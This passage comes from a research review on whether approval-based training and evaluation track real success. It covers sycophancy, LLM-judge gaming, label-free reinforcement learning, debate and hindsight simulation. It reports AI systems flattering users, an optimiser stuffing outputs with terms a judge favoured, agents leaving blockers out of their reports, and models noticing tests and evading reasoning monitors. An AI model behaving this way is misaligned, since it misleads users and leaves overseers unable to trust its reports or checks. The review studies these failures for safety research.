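The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI had reasons to include this reward, because a thumbs-down usually means something is wrong with an answer. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In its early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought the user ratings probably added to the problem, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This fits the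 theory of how RLHF amplifies sycophancy, although OpenAI did not publish the scores needed to test it.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but their concerns were more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction and later called this "the wrong call".

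By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

User approval had entered this process twice, as part of the training reward and as a reason to release the result. If users tend to like flattery, a model trained partly on their ratings will do well in a trial that also measures what they like, so the trial could add little independent evidence. The expert testers were a better check because they applied a different standard. The problem became obvious within two days of the full release, but subtler effects, or effects on fewer people, might have taken far longer to notice.

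In its account, OpenAI is candid about the decision but gives no measurements, so readers can't tell how much more often the new version agreed with false or harmful statements, or how much of the change came from the ratings. The update also included changes involving memory and newer data, and OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. The episode is therefore good evidence that a sycophantic model can pass a developer's checks, but weaker evidence that thumbs-up ratings alone would have made the model sycophantic.

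### Learning an LLM judge's vocabulary

The same problem can arise when an LLM judge replaces human evaluators. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running automatic improvement loops, mostly for reviewing contracts. In each loop, one language model rewrites the instructions given to another, and the loop keeps changes that raise the score. The models themselves don't change.

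In one optimisation loop, an agent had to find contract clauses that broke a company's rules and explain what was wrong with them. An LLM judge passed each explanation that seemed equivalent to a human reviewer's. The share that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding faulty clauses. The optimiser had found that the judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms, and had instructed the agent to begin every explanation with boilerplate full of them. Nothing in the loop's instructions pointed it towards those terms.

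The exact size of the jump is uncertain because the two figures must cover different numbers of cases. The groups of test cases with this kind of check contained at most 19 cases each, and no number of cases up to 19 gives both 23.1% and 80.0%. Wahi does not explain why the numbers differ. A rise this large is still unlikely to come only from that difference, and the boilerplate in the new instructions shows how the optimiser achieved it.

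Two other failures in the same project came from ordinary mistakes. One loop was meant to bring a judge's five-point ratings of code closer to reference ratings. The optimiser replaced the judge's marking guide with a placeholder, and the judge stopped giving ratings in the expected format. The scoring program then filled in a 3 for everything. The 3s had a lower average error than the judge's real ratings (0.92 rather than 0.96), so the loop selected the placeholder as its best version. In another loop, faulty data marked a contract without mandatory tax clauses as acceptable. The agent's correct objection to the contract therefore counted as an error, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

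Wahi selected these cases because they went wrong, so they don't show how common such failures are. Over roughly fifty rounds of improvement, automatic checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. Most lowered the score or broke a fixed limit on what the optimiser could add, and only two involved a score that had risen for the wrong reason. The checks might not have caught the boilerplate, because its score went up and its text broke no rule.

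### What agents leave out of their reports

AI agents now carry out long tasks on their own and then tell the user what they did. A user who can't inspect every step has to judge the work largely from this report, so an agent can gain approval by leaving out whatever went wrong. OpenAI's recent models provide some evidence on how often this happens, but it is mixed.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. It was also better at staying within the scope users had authorised.

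Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety, Saachi Jain, named two evaluations in which the model did worse than its predecessor. One tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope, and the other tested whether it accurately reported its actions. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026), citing *The New York Times*, also attributes the decision to a failure to meet safety standards. Unlike in the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI measured the relevant behaviour before release and based its decision on the results.

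In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they failed more often than it did to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", so OpenAI apparently regards such omissions as deception and not merely poor communication.

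An agent's conduct can evidently improve while its honesty about that conduct gets worse, or the reverse. This is a problem for anyone who judges agents by their reports, because reports would look better if agents took fewer improper actions, but also if they left out more of their failures. The extra instructions worked, which suggests that the models can often report the obstacles but don't by default.

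Models may also recognise when someone is testing them. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. He argues that if tests become more misleading over time, a similar score means that developers are losing ground. That is a reasonable worry about the tests on which the new models matched or beat the old one, but it would not explain the increase in omitted obstacles. A model that behaves better when it notices a test should omit fewer obstacles there, so the true increase would, if anything, be larger than the measured one.

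OpenAI had already begun to measure a related behaviour in GPT-6 Astra. It calls the behaviour *metagaming* when the model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor its work, and *oversight gaming* when the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result of the evaluation. Both measures depend on the model writing such thoughts down. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. A low count could therefore mean either that the model games its evaluators less or that it writes about doing so less.

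None of these results shows that training on approval caused the omissions. It could have, if evaluators or reward models preferred reports that sounded complete. Training for brevity could also have caused them, since a shorter report has less room for what went wrong, and OpenAI advertises that both GPT-6.2 models do better work with fewer output tokens. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by training otherwise identical models with and without each reward and comparing their reports.

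### Constructed settings and products

The experiments that come closest to isolating a cause all used constructed settings. Wen and colleagues knew the right answers and could replace the reward with one for correctness, and Williams and colleagues could set exactly how many users were vulnerable. This control let them connect a flawed reward to a particular behaviour, subject to the doubts about Wen and colleagues' code. But they chose the flaws, including a three-minute limit and users who reward harmful advice, so the rates they measured don't carry over to ChatGPT or any other product.

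The best documented case in products is sycophancy towards real users, though its cause remains partly uncertain because OpenAI changed several things at once. The contract-review loops also ran in production, but a language model gave the approval. People now use the models that failed to mention obstacles, but OpenAI measured those failures in its own tests. A failure rate from a test built to provoke failure is weak evidence of how often users receive a misleading report.

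Targeted manipulation of a vulnerable minority has so far appeared only with simulated users. This is limited reassurance, because the fault would be hard to detect in a real product. Average ratings would rise slightly, standard benchmarks would look normal, and 98% of users would have nothing to complain about, while the manipulated 2% would be giving it a thumbs-up.

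## What can a deployed system learn from when no correct answers arrive?

Developers can test a model against known answers before they release it, but users rarely send back correct answers after that. Researchers call learning and evaluation *label-free* when they use no correct answers. A deployed system can still learn from other signals. Users may say which of two answers they prefer. The system can answer a question several times and check whether the answers agree, or write its own tests and run them on its work. It can also run experiments with noisy results, such as timing a program before and after a change.

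### Choosing between models from users' comparisons

Many services can use several language models, which differ in price and strengths. *Routing* means choosing a model for each question. *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback* (Chiang, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats this as a dueling bandit problem in which the options are models and the best one depends on the question. The router learns only from the user's choice between two answers, whereas in the game of routing between a cheap and an expensive model it has a trusted answer to check against.

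The algorithm assumes that a model's utility for a question is a weighted sum of known features, and that users choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. It has to learn the weights. For each question:

1. It draws two sets of weights at random. A set is more likely to come up if it explains users' past choices well. It also gets a bonus if, according to it, some model would have clearly beaten one of the earlier contestants.
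2. For each set, it finds the model with the highest predicted utility, and those two models answer the question.
3. The user picks an answer, and the algorithm adds the choice to its record.

Early on, the two draws differ a lot, so the router tries many models. As evidence builds up, both draws tend to point to the same model, and exploration fades. If the features are right, regret grows as the number of weights times √T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

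With two simple sets of features for describing the models, regret kept growing at a nearly constant rate. Chiang and colleagues got better results by describing each model by the kinds of question it does well on. They fine-tuned a small program that turns text into a list of numbers, so that questions of the same kind got similar numbers. They averaged the numbers for a few sample questions of each kind, then described each model by a mixture of these averages, weighted by the model's scores. Counting only the kinds of question on which a model ranked in the top three worked better than counting them all.

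On two public datasets of recorded answers, this router had lower regret than versions that used a strong general-purpose text model from OpenAI. On one dataset, MixInstruct, no model was the best choice for more than about 21% of questions, so a service that always used the same model would often miss a better choice.

These tests involved no real users. On the other dataset, RouterBench, Chiang and colleagues generated the simulated users' choices from the models' benchmark scores and also put those scores into each model's description, so the router started with much of the information it was supposed to learn. The method still did better than the OpenAI versions in a harder test that hid all scores for one benchmark and introduced its questions partway through. With real users, the router would learn which model they prefer, and the experiments with time-limited evaluators showed that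 this may be the model whose mistakes are most convincing.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

*Test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL) doesn't need users. The model writes several solutions to a question, and training treats the most common final answer as correct and rewards every solution that reached it. Researchers mostly use TTRL for mathematics, where a program can easily tell whether two final answers match.

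Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model writes five solutions. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right with probability

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68.

If five independent solutions are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. Writing more solutions makes both majority figures more extreme. With 65 solutions, they are about 5% and 95%.

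Training therefore strengthens whichever answer already leads. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that if training with the usual penalty ran to completion on one set of votes, it would multiply the odds of the leading answer by a fixed factor. If the factor is 3, an answer that starts at 60% rises to 82% after one round, 93% after two and 98% after three. This helps when the leading answer is right, but if the right answer started with the other 40%, it falls to 2%.

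The same paper extends this analysis to rewards for confidence, which depend on the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. These rewards also strengthen what the model already tends to do, but they fail in different ways. Rewarding the total probability of a solution led to very short solutions, because every extra word lowers the total. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

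He et al. trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority-vote rewards worked at least as well as rewards based on correct answers. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy on test problems fell. They tuned the settings for five kinds of label-free reward, and nearly every combination eventually failed. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

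Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems did not cause collapse, but training on 512 or more always did. The researchers then trained the model on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority votes were wrong. The model became certain of its wrong answers, yet it improved on two other sets of problems.

### Why wrong votes can still give useful updates

Training on wrong votes can help a model, which is surprising if votes only strengthen its existing answers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at a whole batch of questions together. All the questions share the model's parameters, and each training step adds up the changes from all of them. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. A wrong vote therefore hardly affects its own question,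 and the effect of wrong votes depends on whether the errors from many questions push the model in the same direction.

A hundred errors of size 1 add up to about 10 if their directions are unrelated and to 100 if they share a direction. The useful parts of the updates share a direction, so in a large batch they outweigh unrelated errors. Wilson and colleagues tested this by comparing the update's direction under various rewards with its direction under correct answers. In the table, 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions, and values slightly above 1 come from sampling error.

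| Reward | Share of solutions marked wrongly | Agreement in direction |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct answers with random errors | 20% | 1.01 |
| Correct answers with errors that depend on length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Correct answers with errors that depend on length | 31% | −0.13 |
| A public reward model | not applicable | 0.98 |

The length-dependent errors always counted against long correct solutions and in favour of short incorrect ones. This bias applies to every case, like the manager's preference for confident prose, and did far more harm than an equal number of random mistakes.

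Wilson and colleagues also trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 20 steps, once with votes and once with correct answers. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard test problems. After training with votes, it was right on 13 of those 66. Drawing new samples from the untrained model would be expected to fix about a third as many. The model had not trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on others.

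Training with correct answers still gave better results than training with votes. On 500 test problems, the majority answer from 64 solutions was right 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after training with votes, and 84.5% after training with correct answers. Single-solution accuracy rose by similar amounts, 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with correct answers. Training with votes thus mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting.

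### How collapse spreads from one problem to others

The errors did not cancel completely. Wilson and colleagues found a slight similarity of 0.03 between errors from different training steps, compared with 0.40 for updates from correct answers, and the errors built up a little faster than unrelated ones would. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) gives a theory of how a small shared error could grow until it ruins the whole model.

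In Ding's simplest model, each problem has two possible answers and two parameters, one its own and one shared with all the other problems. The shared parameter could stand for a general tendency towards short answers or towards a particular number. With N problems, each problem's own parameter gets 1/N of the training signal, while the shared one gets signals from all of them. Adding problems therefore makes the model slower to settle on an answer to each one, but a chance bias in the shared parameter grows just as fast as before. With enough problems, this bias determines the model's answers before it has settled on them individually, and it gives the same answer to every problem.

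With three samples per vote, the tilt grows only while the model gives its preferred answers less than 79% of the time. Collapse becomes likely at around

N = 2.6/(λ² × G)

problems, where λ is the strength of the shared parameter's effect and G shrinks to zero as the model's starting confidence approaches 79%. Ding obtained the 2.6 from simulations. With λ = 0.1 and a starting confidence of 62%, G is 0.51 and the formula gives about 500 problems, close to the 536 in the simulation. Doubling λ would reduce this to about a quarter. Simulated models that started above 79% never collapsed.

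This would explain why He and colleagues saw collapse only with larger training sets, but Ding did not test the theory on a language model. The closest test used a small network of the same general type, whose task was to determine whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. A version designed to have no shared direction never collapsed, and adding a shared direction back made it collapse. Predictions of whether collapse was more likely than not, based on the network before training, were right in only 71% of cases and usually underestimated the risk.

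Ding also tried rewarding the network for using both answers equally often. The network then stopped giving the same answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers followed some pattern unrelated to the task. An operator who checked only that the answers varied would have missed the failure.

### Damage that averages hide

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked how three small models did on individual problems while training on them with majority votes. The models could solve 44.5% of the problems both before and after training. Accuracy fell on 21.6%, and only 0.7% counted as newly learned. The damage varied greatly by model, affecting 53.8% of a 500-problem set for a three-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.8% for a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

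Lin and colleagues describe these problems as going from correct to incorrect, which seems too strong. The Llama model's average accuracy on the 500 problems rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. If it had failed every damaged problem, it could have scored at most 46.2%. It must still have solved many of them some of the time, unless the two results come from different points in training.

A deployed system can't measure such losses directly, but it can track its *flip rate*, the share of problems whose leading answer has changed since the previous step. The flip rate dropped before accuracy visibly did. Among the problems the Llama model ended up getting wrong, the right answer won about 58% of votes early in training and almost none by the final third. Since a steady vote may also have settled on the right answer, the researchers treat a problem as risky if its leading answer used to change often and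 now dominates. They skip some updates on such problems. While votes are still unstable, they reduce the rewards and give a little credit to popular minority answers. These changes raised average accuracy across four benchmarks from 24.1% to 29.2% for the Llama model, and by 2 to 3 points for two Qwen models.

He et al. propose a different warning sign, the step at which the voted rewards stop matching the true ones. Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary training on correct answers. Checking whether a reward matches the true one requires correct answers, although they state that their measure needs none. The measure may help a developer choose a model to train, but a deployed system could not use it to decide when to stop.

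Wrong votes look mostly harmless in Wilson and colleagues' work and destructive in Lin and colleagues', but the two teams trained their models differently. Wilson and colleagues used new problems at every step, stopped after 20 steps and tested the model on other problems. Lin and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same problems and tested on those, so a mistake on one problem comes back on every pass and can build up. The model matters too, since Wilson and colleagues trained only a Qwen model, and Qwen models sometimes improve even when rewards have nothing to do with correctness.

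The 32 problems with wrong votes fit both results, because the model got worse on those problems and better on others. A small training set seems to protect the model's general ability but not its answers to the problems in the set. This is a drawback for test-time training, which is meant to solve those same problems.

### Learning from a second model

A model can't correct its most common mistake by taking a majority vote among its own answers, but another model may not share that mistake. In *Co-RL*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) train two models side by side and reward each for matching the other's majority answer. They prove that, for a question with two possible answers and two models that learn at the same speed, both models converge on the right answer if their initial chances of giving it add up to more than 1, and on the wrong answer if they add up to less. A model rewarded for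 matching its own majority answer needs an initial chance above 1/2 to converge on the right answer.

Suppose one model is right 80% of the time on a question and the other 30%. On its own, the second model would converge on the wrong answer, but together they both converge on the right one. If the chances are 60% and 30%, however, the first model would have converged on the right answer on its own, but pairing leads both to the wrong one. In effect, both models converge on the answer favored by the model with the stronger lean. Pairing therefore helps if that model is usually right when the two disagree.

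Yang and colleagues paired Qwen and Llama models, trained them on mathematics problems and tested them on seven benchmarks in mathematics, coding and science. In the best version, one model in each pair saw reworded questions. Average scores rose by 3.0 to 7.9 points over the original models, compared with 1.4 to 5.2 for TTRL, and were slightly higher than after training with correct answers. More varied pairs did better. By the end of training, models from the same family agreed on 79.8% of questions, models from different families on 68.4%, and pairs with reworded questions on 60.4%.

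At the end of training, paired models scored about 22 points higher than TTRL on one set of mathematics problems. In the main comparison, the gap for the same two models on the same problems was only 2 to 5 points, so most of the 22 points probably came from TTRL's late collapse. Someone with correct answers could avoid that loss by stopping training earlier, but a system without them could not identify when to stop, so it benefits more from stable training.

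Two models can still share a misconception, and rewarding them for agreeing then rewards the misconception. Schemes such as peer prediction, which pay evaluators based on how their reports compare with one another's, have to deal with a similar problem.

### Evaluators that an agent designs for itself

Many agents do tasks that end in a changed booking or an updated account, not a final answer that can be put to a vote. In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues (2026) had a model write its own evaluator for such tasks. The model read the public rules, descriptions of the available tools and three sample tasks without answers. It then wrote instructions for one to three LLM judges and rules for combining their verdicts, and the researchers froze the evaluator.

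After each attempt, a program checks what changed, such as database records, and the judges assess those changes along with the agent's account. This makes it harder for an agent to pass by sounding successful. If the attempt fails, the agent gets feedback and one more try. The second attempt replaces the first only if it passes or scores higher by a wide margin.

The researchers tested GPT-5.5 on simulated customer service and on tasks that involve writing code to operate apps. The model completed 6.0 percentage points more tasks with the self-designed evaluator than without it, though the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.3 to 12.3. In a second set of tests, the gain was 7.8 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 15.1. Removing the second attempt lowered the completion rate by 7.8 points, with a drop in all five repeats, while most of the other parts made no clear difference.

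The evaluator was useful even though its pass rate was a very poor estimate of the agent's success rate. In one run, it passed 6% of airline tasks when the agent had completed 66%. An evaluator this strict causes many unnecessary retries, but the rule for replacing the first attempt prevents most of them from doing harm.

The judges and the agent were also the same model, so they could miss the same mistakes. In a smaller test with Claude Opus 4.8 on telecom tasks, the judges gave failed attempts slightly higher scores than successful ones. A perfect judge choosing between the same attempts would have raised the success rate by 18.4 points.

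### Buying a few correct answers

A system may be able to pay an expert to check a few cases, as in the audit game. The voting results suggest that these checks would help most with mistakes that recur across many questions, because random errors tend to cancel out. Checks should also help more if they come early, while the leading answer still changes, because a vote that has settled on a wrong answer rarely switches to the right one. None of these experiments tested a system that chose which cases to have checked.

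Asgari and colleagues tested how much an agent improves when an expert provides correct verdicts on ten early tasks in each setting. They used six verdicts to propose changes to the evaluator and four to decide whether to accept those changes. The agent then completed 2.0 percentage points more tasks than with the label-free evaluator, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 3.8.

The labels may have contributed little to this gain. It was 3.2 points on the app tasks and 0.8 on customer service, but the procedure changed only the evaluator for retail customer service and left those for the app tasks as they were. The model wrote new label-free evaluators for each repeat, while the calibrated ones stayed the same, so some of the difference may come from which evaluators it happened to write.

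The researchers also gave ten graded attempts to a rival method that keeps a written list of lessons. Its success rate rose from 81.2% to 84.0%, but the interval for that change ran from −4.6 to 10.2 points. Five repeats of 50 tasks are too few to tell whether ten graded attempts help more than this or not at all.

### Bounding how often an agent is right

Sometimes an agent's decision has a measurable effect, but the measurements are noisy. If a coding agent changes a program to make it faster, some test runs will be faster and others slower, and nobody observes the true average. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Cho, Lindon and Kallus, 2026) shows how to bound the share of an agent's decisions that were correct without determining whether any particular decision was correct.

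The method uses *e-values*. An e-value against a claim is a number, zero or higher, whose average is at most 1 if the claim is true. A large value is evidence against the claim, and a true claim has at most a 5% chance of producing a value of 20 or more. Experimenters can multiply e-values from successive measurements and stop whenever they like, whereas stopping at will would invalidate many ordinary statistical tests.

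Suppose an agent makes ten changes, and each gets an e-value e against the claim that it was correct. An upper limit on the share of correct changes is the average of

max(1 − w(e − 1), 0),

where w is a weight chosen in advance. A correct change adds at least 1 on average, because its e averages at most 1, and an incorrect one adds at least 0. Take w = 0.25, and suppose four changes have an e-value of 5 and the other six have 0.5. The four add nothing and the six add 1.125 each, so the upper limit is 6.75/10, or 67.5%. Evidence against the claim that a change was incorrect gives a lower limit in the same way.

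These limits are correct on average over many runs, but either could be wrong in a particular run, so Cho and colleagues also construct confidence sets. They consider every possible pattern of correct and incorrect decisions and place an imaginary bet of 1 unit against each. If a pattern is true, the bet against it has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10 units. They discard the patterns whose bets end at 10 units or more, and the shares of correct decisions in the remaining patterns form a 90% confidence set.

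The statistician has to choose bets that allow for agents reacting to evidence. In one example, a false alarm about a good change leads the agent to ship a bad fix. If the statistician chooses the bets separately for each pattern, the set misses the truth 14.5% of the time, above the guaranteed maximum of 10%. Using the same bets for all patterns reduces this to 4.5%.

As a demonstration, Cho and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each propose up to 50 changes to speed up NetworkX, a Python package for analysing networks. They timed each change on 10 to 150 test cases that the agents had not seen, stopping early if the evidence became strong. When a change had to cut the running time by at least 5% to count as correct, the lower limit for Opus was about 15% and the upper limit for Haiku was 11%. These limits hold on average, and each agent ran only once. The researchers call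 this a case study, not a rigorous evaluation.

The method needs measurements of the outcome that matters. For someone who wants faster code, running time is close to that outcome. Another of their examples is an agent that changes a website to increase users' engagement. The same calculations would show how often its changes increased engagement, but not whether the users were better off.

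## Can evaluation be arranged so that approval tracks success?

An audit gives an agent some direct evidence about outcomes, and a model of the evaluator's beliefs helps it interpret the judgments it receives. Researchers have also tried to improve the judgments themselves by showing evaluators the consequences of the work, letting a second AI argue against it, scoring evaluators by a rule that favours honesty, and training judges on cases with known outcomes.

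### Judging after the consequences

A shopper asks a chatbot whether a television has 8K resolution, and the chatbot wrongly says yes. If the shopper rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation, the false answer earns a good rating. A rating given after delivery would be much lower, but to train the chatbot on such ratings, developers would have to wait for them and let real people follow bad advice. *RLHS* instead proposes *hindsight simulation*, in which a language model simulates what happens after the user acts on the advice, and the evaluator judges after seeing the simulated result.

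The difference between the two ratings is in whose beliefs they depend on. Let z be the user's state of mind after the conversation, and let U(s, z) be the utility the user can expect if the world is in state s. Then

foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × U(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) × U(s, z),

where both sums run over the possible states. The user gives state s the probability b(s | z), and the simulator gives it P(s). The chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the user more optimistic. It can't change P(s), provided that the simulator never reads the conversation. What it tells the user still matters, but only through what the user then decides to do.

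The researchers tested this on simulated shopping, where the chatbot could see a table of prices and features for three products and the user could not. True utility was 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product, somewhat less for a more expensive suitable one, 0 for buying nothing, and −1 for buying a product that lacked the feature the user needed. During training, a large language model played the user, the simulator and the evaluator. A seven-billion-parameter chatbot trained on immediate ratings reached a satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its users' average true utility was −0.71. Training with hindsight simulation instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised true utility to 0.18.

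They then recruited 200 people to shop using replies from two trained versions of another model. Participants decided whether to buy, rated the chatbot, and rated it again after buyers had learned whether their product met the requirement. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
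| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were nearly the same, although one chatbot left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. The study had real participants but no real purchases, and it covered only ten shopping scenarios.

A less accurate simulator did not ruin the method. With the chatbot's own seven-billion-parameter model as the simulator, true utility was still 0.12. But the kind of error matters as well as the amount. Suppose the simulator misjudges whether a product is suitable in one case out of five, at random. The cheapest suitable product then scores 0.6 on average and an unsuitable one −0.6, so the chatbot still learns to recommend suitable products. If the simulator instead always assumes that a product has any feature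 the seller left unspecified, every such product looks suitable, and the chatbot learns to steer users towards them. Training then exploits the simulator's mistake, as it can with mistakes in a reward model.

The paper's theory instead covers how far ahead the evaluator gets to look. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts for 10% less than the one before, stopping after 20 steps could shift a comparison by up to 1.1 units, and stopping after 50 steps by only 0.05. This assumes that the steps the evaluator sees are accurate. The manager with the two reports on Japan could watch a simulation that runs to 2050, but that would be a third forecast that nobody could check.

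### Arguments before a judge

In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend opposing answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. If training rewards the winner, and if refuting a lie is easier than lying convincingly, the best strategy is to defend the truth. A manager who would miss a false assumption in a market report might recognise it once a rival system points it out.

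In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of 100 questions about technologies that most people know little about. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose an answer, read one debate and chose again. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about the technology, such as that supersonic airliners never existed.

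Debate raised the participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison condition called *consultancy*, a single AI argued for one answer, which could be right or wrong, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The low starting point makes the gain from debate look larger than it may be. The percentages match 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. If those people had ignored the debate and tossed coins, their accuracy would still have risen from 41% to about 50%. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval around 57.6% runs from about 47% to 67%. Another of the experiments gives some support, as accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after participants read a debate, though this rise was not significant once the researchers had corrected for the number of tests. Debate probably helps people on questions like these, but by less than 16 points.

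When those participants then discussed the question in groups, they did no better. But pooling people's separate votes worked well. With votes weighted by confidence, small groups were right 65.3% of the time after debates, up from 45.8% before. Individuals who said they were very confident after a debate were also right more often, about 75% of the time.

The results for AI judges were mixed.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
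|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these models probably knew the answers from their training data, so they had little to learn from the debates. When the researchers also told the judges to hold a general belief about each technology, which was false half the time, all of the large models in the table started at around 50%. Debate then significantly improved two of the five, GPT-4o (to 60.9%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (to 60.1%). The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the results.

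### Critics and cooperating experts

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* whether debate could supply the rewards for training. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a second model, the critic, decided whether the solution was right and argued for its verdict. A weaker model then judged the solution. In the comparison condition, only the model that had written the solution argued. The researchers knew which solutions were right and scored the judges by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to performance on right and on wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

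Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five combinations of models. The judges' rate of approving wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points. This drop is probably the most valuable improvement for training, because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for bad work.

The critic made no difference in the other two combinations, where it was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. These judges also did less checking of their own when they had a critic. In a sample of correct verdicts from one of them, the judge had checked the solution in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

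Further rounds of argument added nothing to the critic's opening statement, so a developer could use a single critique and skip the rest. But Elasky and colleagues did not train any model on these verdicts, and their critics had never been rewarded for persuading the judge, as they would be in debate training.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes cooperation as an alternative to debate. Two strong models that have given different answers look for the *crux*, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. After each exchange, either model may keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model, the judge, gives the final answer when they agree or after five rounds. On 620 expert-level exam questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly, the judge was right 62.1% of the time on average, compared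 with 49.2% after a debate.

The judge contributed almost nothing to this result. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the two models reached agreement on 607 questions, and the judge accepted their joint answer on 605 of them. The stronger model of each pair was right 64.6% of the time on its own, so anyone who knew which model was stronger would have done slightly better by skipping the procedure and using that model's answers. The average gain over debate was 4.3 points for one pair of models and 21.3 for the other.

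Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honestly looking for the right answer. Even then, the model with the right answer sometimes gave it up, and the two agreed on the wrong one. A judge who accepts nearly every consensus does not protect against this.

### Why debate helps some AI judges and not others

Much of the conflict between these results comes from differences in how much the judge could learn from the debate. In earlier experiments, debaters could quote from a text the judge was not allowed to read, and debate helped AI judges a lot. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and their own AI judges already had most of what they needed.

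Another difference is whether the speakers chose their own side. Carro and colleagues assigned the sides, so a debater's defense of an answer was no evidence that it was right. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments decided for themselves whether to agree, which made their choice informative. In the three successful combinations, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's. In the cooperative procedure, the judge adopted the experts' answer.

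AI judges therefore seem to gain mainly by adopting the opinion of a better-informed model. This works if the stronger model is trying to be right. Debate was supposed to make oversight possible when the stronger model isn't trying to be right, and these experiments provide little evidence about that case.

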